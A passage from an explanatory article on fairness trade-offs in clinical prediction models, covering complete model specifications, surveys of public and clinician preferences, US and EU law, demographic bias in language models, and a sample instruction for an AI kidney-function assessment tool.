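Choosing carefully which patients to collect data from reduces the problem. If the planner already knows how patients' characteristics vary within each group, Fallah and colleagues advise collecting more outcomes from the group with more weight and more varied patients. If she doesn't, and the groups differ greatly in how those characteristics relate to the outcome, they suggest collecting similar numbers from each. She can oversample group B without giving its patients more moral weight.

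Some groups will still be too small to test. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, sort patients into "pockets" of people with similar predictors of the outcome, then use separate data to check the predictions in each pocket. They test a pocket only if it has at least 100 observations and the model predicts at least 10 patients with the outcome and 10 without. To compare two groups within a pocket, they require the same of each group. They report the other pockets as untested instead of merging them with larger ones. Where there is enough data, they also report how large an error the results rule out, so a hospital can tell whether a finding of no gap is evidence that no large gap exists.

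### What a complete specification contains

A specification is complete if two developers who follow it with the same data would choose the same model. It needs seven items, shown here for the eye clinic.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Refer the patient to a specialist if the risk score is 10% or more. |
| Outcome and its known flaws | The outcome is disease that a specialist confirms within three months. Patients who miss the appointment have no result, and more of them are in group B. |
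| Groups | Check groups A and B, and each of them by age and sex. Report any group with fewer than 100 cases as untested. |
| Value of each error | A missed case is as bad as nine needless referrals, in every group. |
| Floor or weight | Sensitivity must be at least 73% in every tested group. |
| Tolerated loss | The model may find up to 40 fewer cases per 1,000 than the best-average model. The false positive rate may not exceed 12% in any group. |
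| Stopping and review | Review the results every six months and after any change of camera. Return to human readers if the whole confidence interval for a group's sensitivity is below the floor. |

The items must be consistent. A threshold of 10% implies that a needed referral is worth nine needless ones, so a hospital that changes one of these numbers must change the other. The tolerated loss must also be large enough for at least one model to meet the floor. Model 3 finds 38 fewer cases per 1,000 than model 1, so it passes, but a limit of 30 would have ruled out every model. The hospital should specify which requirement it will relax in that case, or that it will keep its human readers.

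The hospital should specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to meet the floor. Model 3's estimated sensitivity of 75% meets it, but with 100 cases from group B the hospital can't rule out a true sensitivity of 67%. It might accept that risk for six months while it collects more data, but it should decide whether to do so before it sees the results.

The description of the outcome should also cover what happens once doctors start using the model. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* explains that effective treatment can make a correct model look wrong. If doctors give statins to everyone with a high score, some of the predicted heart attacks never happen, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Treating one group more than another can therefore create an apparent calibration gap between them. To address this,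 the study estimates what would have happened without treatment, which requires good records of who received it.

Finally, the stopping rule needs data that ordinary care doesn't produce. The clinic's specialists see only the patients the model refers, so nobody would notice the cases it misses. Under model 3, if the false positive rate is 10%, about 1,670 people in group B get no referral, and 50 of them have the disease. A specialist who re-read photographs from a random 300 of these people would find about nine missed cases. This count is a rough basis for a decision, but without it the hospital could not tell whether the model was still meeting its floor.

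## Who should set the values, and what should a general AI system be told?

In the eye clinic example, switching from model 1 to model 3 was right only if a missed case in group B counted more than 4.8 times as much as one in group A. No dataset contains the right weight, so somebody has to choose it. Developers, clinicians, patients, the public and regulators all have some claim to do so.

Developers often choose the values by default, because they build the model before anyone else sees it. Hoche and colleagues would leave most of the choice to developers. In their framework, the developer picks the fairness measure, decides which gaps to correct and sets the goal, and can consult clinicians about which gaps come from the illness itself. They concede that no general criteria exist for picking the measure, but offer some guidance, such as tolerating more false alarms when a missed case needs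 immediate treatment. The weakness of this arrangement is that developers don't bear the consequences of missed cases or needless biopsies.

Clinicians see both, but their priorities can differ from their patients'. Chakradeo and colleagues, who include three clinicians and three patients, discuss the scores that doctors use to track Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis in children. Clinician researchers developed these scores without involving patients. Children whose disease counts as mild often still suffer from fatigue, which matters a great deal to them but is often ignored by clinicians. A model could predict such a score equally well for every group and still miss what families care about.

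Researchers who work with health data are willing to trade some accuracy for fairness, according to *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey of roughly 70 people in public health. Of those surveyed, 84% would accept some loss of accuracy, 6% would accept a significant loss and 10% would accept none. Their top priority was that recommendations should not be worse for any income group, which they ranked above equal recommendations across groups. But 81% did little or no monitoring of fairness, so most would not find out whether their chosen trade-off was working.

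### What people choose when researchers ask them

The largest study of the public's view is *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 1,975 American adults to choose between two algorithms. One ignored traits such as sex and race and was more accurate overall, but misclassified a disadvantaged group more often. The other was less accurate but affected the groups equally. Each person made 12 choices, four each about loans, insurance and healthcare, with details that the researchers varied at random.

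People chose the equal algorithm 53.5% of the time overall and 51.9% in healthcare. Support fell substantially as the loss of accuracy grew, and rose from 47% to 61% as the disadvantage under the accurate algorithm grew from 5% to 20%.

The researchers worried that people had not understood the percentages. In a second experiment, 594 adults chose between loan algorithms described in counts, such as how many of every 100 qualified women the bank would wrongly turn down. These are the estimated chances that a person would choose the equal algorithm.

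| Loss of accuracy | First study, in percentages | Second study, in counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Not tested | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | Not tested | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | Excluded because of a misprint |

People seemed more sensitive to lost accuracy when they saw counts. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the second study also used different people, covered only loans, and reminded participants that accuracy affected the bank's profits.

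The second study also provides little evidence about levelling down. In one version, the accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the equal one wrongly refused 15% of each. If there were as many qualified women as qualified men, both algorithms would wrongly refuse the same total number of people, and the lost accuracy would consist of bad loans, which cost the bank money. In medicine, the equivalent errors are false positives, which patients bear.

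Groups of respondents disagreed widely. In the first study, the chance of choosing the equal algorithm was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans, and 66% for Black respondents and 54% for White respondents. If a hospital set the weight it gives to equal performance at the national average, many people on both sides would reject that weight.

Scarcity made no difference to people's choices, although Paulus and Kent think it determines whether group fairness criteria apply at all. Perhaps the public disagrees with them, or perhaps one line in a table of seven attributes didn't convey what scarcity would mean for the people who went without.

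Beliefs about the cause of a gap matter too. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) described a cancer model to 85 people, most of whom knew some machine learning. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: 88% accurate for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

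Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know how accurate the models were. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. They were most comfortable with a gap when the group with less data had the better results, which suggested that the task itself was harder for the other group.

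The preference for accuracy of 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B over 88% for both was statistically weak, but any such preference is odd. Equal accuracy at 88% would be better for Race B and no worse for Race A, so utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians would all choose it. Tong and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the original figures. Ratings like these are evidence about how patients may react to a tool, but they are a poor basis for setting weights.

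Surveys that infer people's preferred fairness criterion from their judgments of individual predictions also give conflicting results. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) found that members of the public put most weight on equal accuracy and almost none on calibration when comparing patients by age or gender. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) tested a model against surgeons' decisions. For race, participants gave a weight of 0.44 to equal errors given the surgeon's decision, 0.42 to sufficiency (which is closely related to calibration), and 0.14 to similar predictions for each group regardless of the surgeon's decision. The two surveys used different tools and different lists of criteria, so either result could be a product of the task.

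Patients may care more about other things. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI would diagnose a rash.

| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
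| A clinician is present | 18.4 points |
| Training data represents the US population, compared with no information | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues found that telling people the training data was disproportionately White, male and wealthy had no clear effect compared with telling them nothing. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on a note about training data to warn patients. A direct statement, such as "this test misses more cancers in people with dark skin", would tell patients what the imbalance means for them, but the researchers didn't test one.

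Surveys are most useful for ruling out options and finding disagreements that a hospital needs to discuss. To set a weight, the hospital would have to show people from each affected group the expected number of missed cases and false alarms, then check whether their answers stayed the same when it presented the same numbers differently.

### What American law settles

American hospitals have to make these choices within limits set by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) bars providers that receive federal money from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The definition includes non-automated tools, so it covers paper charts as well as neural networks. The list does not include income, although the public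 health researchers put income groups first.

Since May 2025, providers have also had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use any of these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they identify. According to a letter from the HHS civil rights office, the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying risks. The rule also sets no fairness measure, maximum gap or weight.

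A court struck down the wider rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but HHS (2026) confirmed in a notice that the other provisions remain in force. Section 92.210 still applied in October 2026, according to Luan and colleagues.

Enforcement is weaker than the text suggests. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it (Executive Order 14281). In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the anti-discrimination law at issue in the transplant lawsuits. HHS did the same in July 2026, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

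LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI, so it leaves section 92.210 in place. The change also deleted a provision that let programmes give race special consideration to reach groups they were not serving adequately. A hospital that wants a lower treatment threshold for an underserved racial group has lost one possible legal argument for it.

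The law is least clear about tools that perform unequally without using a protected trait. Luan and colleagues say that a difference in accuracy is not necessarily unlawful, and that nobody has settled how far the general ban applies to such tools. But when HHS proposed the rule, it listed prognostic scores that perform differently by race, even when race is not an input, among the uses that concerned it. It also said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they hadn't developed, but could be liable for decisions they made based on them.

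The kidney equations are an awkward case. A hospital still using the 2009 equation would have to identify it because it uses race. The 2021 equation doesn't use race but has more than twice the differential bias. Both equations also use age and sex, so both belong on the hospital's list. The duty to reduce risk covers discrimination "resulting from the tool's use" and isn't limited to the trait that put the tool on the list. A hospital could therefore read the duty as covering the racial gap in the 2021 equation, but that reading is arguable.

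An X-ray model that takes only an image might never be added to the list. Yet *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, points out that such models can infer a patient's race with high accuracy. A hospital that checks only the named inputs would miss this.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. The developer of such a system must examine the training data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Under strict conditions, the developer may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. The instructions for use must report performance for specific groups where appropriate, and the design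 must allow human oversight.

These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026, moves the date to 2 August 2028. Like the American rule, the Act does not specify whether to prioritize calibration or equal error rates, so a developer could meet the Act's data duties and still have to decide which patients get the larger errors.

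### How language models handle a patient's demographics

A hospital can set a floor or a welfare weight in a predictive model, but a general AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude has no such setting. These systems are language models, which learn to produce text from a large collection of documents. Their developers then train them further on feedback, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A hospital can add written instructions and worked examples. The documents, feedback, instructions and examples can all convey values, and those values can conflict. For example, raters may have preferred identical answers for all patients, while the hospital's instructions require a different drug dose for older patients.

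A model may repeat outdated medicine because its training data includes decades of papers that used race-adjusted formulas. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four models nine questions, five times each. Every model gave some answers based on discredited ideas about race, and answers sometimes changed when the researchers repeated a question. Some answers about kidney function used the old race adjustment and justified it with claims about Black people's muscle mass. Newer models have replaced all four, so the study is now more useful as a list of test questions than as a measure of current performance.

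A model can also change its advice when only the patient's demographic description changes. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no demographic label, and the other 31 had labels such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

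The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors judged appropriate. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income. Recommending more care was therefore not always better, since a needless psychiatric referral can harm a patient, as a missed scan can.

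A developer who responds by training the model to ignore demographics creates the opposite problem. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 16,000 questions about whether to treat groups differently. For example, American law on compulsory military service applies only to men, so a correct answer has to distinguish between men and women. Wang and colleagues call this ability difference awareness, and found that common methods of reducing bias could make it worse. Their questions were not clinical, but doctors face the same problem. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives the example of a skin cancer tool that should take skin tone into account when screening, but not let it affect a patient's access to care.

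Instructions can change the values a model applies as well as the facts it uses. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, asked GPT-4 whether a short boy should receive growth hormone. It supported treatment when they told it to answer as the boy's specialist and opposed it when they told it to answer as his insurer's representative. The two answers could differ without either containing a factual error. A hospital that buys a system with built-in instructions should therefore find out what they are and who wrote them.

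The companies' own guidance is less specific than a clinical decision requires. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, models should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant context and apply the same standards to similar cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists fairness among many values that Claude should weigh. These principles are reasonable for a system that answers questions on every subject, but they can't resolve the dispute over kidney equations, which is largely about whether race is relevant context.

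### A vague instruction and a specific one

Suppose a hospital tells its AI system, "Be fair to all groups when you assess kidney function." The system could defend either the 2009 or the 2021 equation as fair, depending on what it takes equality to mean. If the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 mg/dl is Black, the 2009 equation gives him an estimate of 21 and the 2021 equation gives him 19. Only the 2021 estimate is low enough to meet the transplant threshold of 20, so by choosing an equation the system would be making the hospital's decision for it.

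In the sample instruction below, the cut-off of 20 comes from the transplant rules. The range for extra testing is only an example, and the hospital's kidney specialists would need to approve it.

> You are helping the kidney team decide whether an adult may qualify to start waiting time for a transplant, which requires a GFR of 20 or less. Use the hospital's calculator for the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, and do not apply a race multiplier or guess the patient's race. In the validation study, the median estimate was 3.6 points too low for Black adults and 3.9 points too high for other adults. The study included very few Black adults with a GFR below 30, so the error near 20 is uncertain. Do not adjust a patient's result by these figures. If the estimate is between 15 and 26, recommend a cystatin C test and calculate a second estimate with the 2021 equation that uses both markers. If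 the two estimates disagree about eligibility, do not choose between them. Refer the case to the kidney specialist, who will apply the transplant programme's written policy, and ask whether to measure GFR directly. Ask the specialist about direct measurement too if the patient has unusually high or low muscle mass. Do not delay a referral while the patient waits for a test. Give the doctor and patient every estimate, the equation behind it and the known error by group, and explain that the hospital chose the equation.

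The last item matters because, although asking for cystatin C makes the estimate more accurate for both groups, the study by Ku and colleagues raised the possibility that it also leaves Black patients with less time before dialysis. If so, a programme that always follows the combined estimate is choosing equal kidney function at listing over equal time before dialysis. The transplant programme should make that choice openly, within national rules, instead of leaving it to an AI system or to whichever doctor is on duty.

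The hospital can test whether the system follows the instruction by changing one fact at a time. If the hospital describes the 50-year-old man as Black, then as White, then without mentioning race, the estimate should be 19 each time. If it describes a woman with the same age and creatinine, the estimate should fall to 14, because the equation uses sex. A system that ignored all demographics would pass the race test but fail the sex test. The hospital should run each test many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question, and repeat them all whenever the developer updates the model.

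The instruction also has to change with the decision. For a living donor, the dangerous error is overestimating kidney function. For a drug dose, the hospital would have to specify the drug and its cut-off.

### When the system should apply a rule, show options or ask a person

When patients compete for the same resource, the system should apply a trade-off that others have already set. If each transplant candidate could pick an equation, everyone would pick the one with the lowest estimate, and candidates with well-informed doctors would do so first. The system should also apply a preset trade-off when a decision is too urgent to discuss, such as an intensive care alarm. In both cases, the hospital or public body that runs the programme should publish the rule in advance so that patients can challenge it.

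When a decision mainly affects one patient, the system should present the options and let the patient choose. The woman with a 4% risk of heart attack or stroke can reasonably accept or refuse a statin. The system should tell her how many people like her would benefit, how many would take the drug needlessly, and how uncertain the estimate is for her group. She can then decide how high a risk would justify taking the drug. Her risk doesn't depend on her preferences, so the system shouldn't raise or lower the estimate to steer her towards a particular choice.

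Sometimes the patient can also choose the model. In the diabetes study by Coots and colleagues, the race-free model underestimated risk for Asian people. If an Asian man's score falls just below the 1.5% threshold for a blood test, the system could tell him about the underestimate and offer the test anyway. This gives him the useful part of the information without a formula that assigns him a racial average. It would be less practical if tests were scarce or if the gap in risk were large enough to need an exact correction.

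The system should refer the choice to a person when its instructions are silent or conflict, when the patient belongs to a group that nobody has tested, or when someone asks it to alter an estimate so that a patient qualifies. A kidney specialist can judge whether a patient's muscle mass makes creatinine misleading. But the specialist should not decide alone how to weigh missed cases in one group against missed cases in another, because patients would then get different treatment depending on which doctor they saw. That decision should go to a committee that includes patients from the affected groups and has authority over the policy.

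Referring a case to a doctor doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors reviewed the algorithm's recommendations but did little to correct its racial bias. Participants in the study by Bracic and colleagues strongly preferred a visit with a clinician present, so a doctor's presence may increase trust even if the doctor never corrects an error. A hospital that relies on doctors as a safeguard should record how often they overrule the system, for which patients, and whether later tests confirm their decisions.
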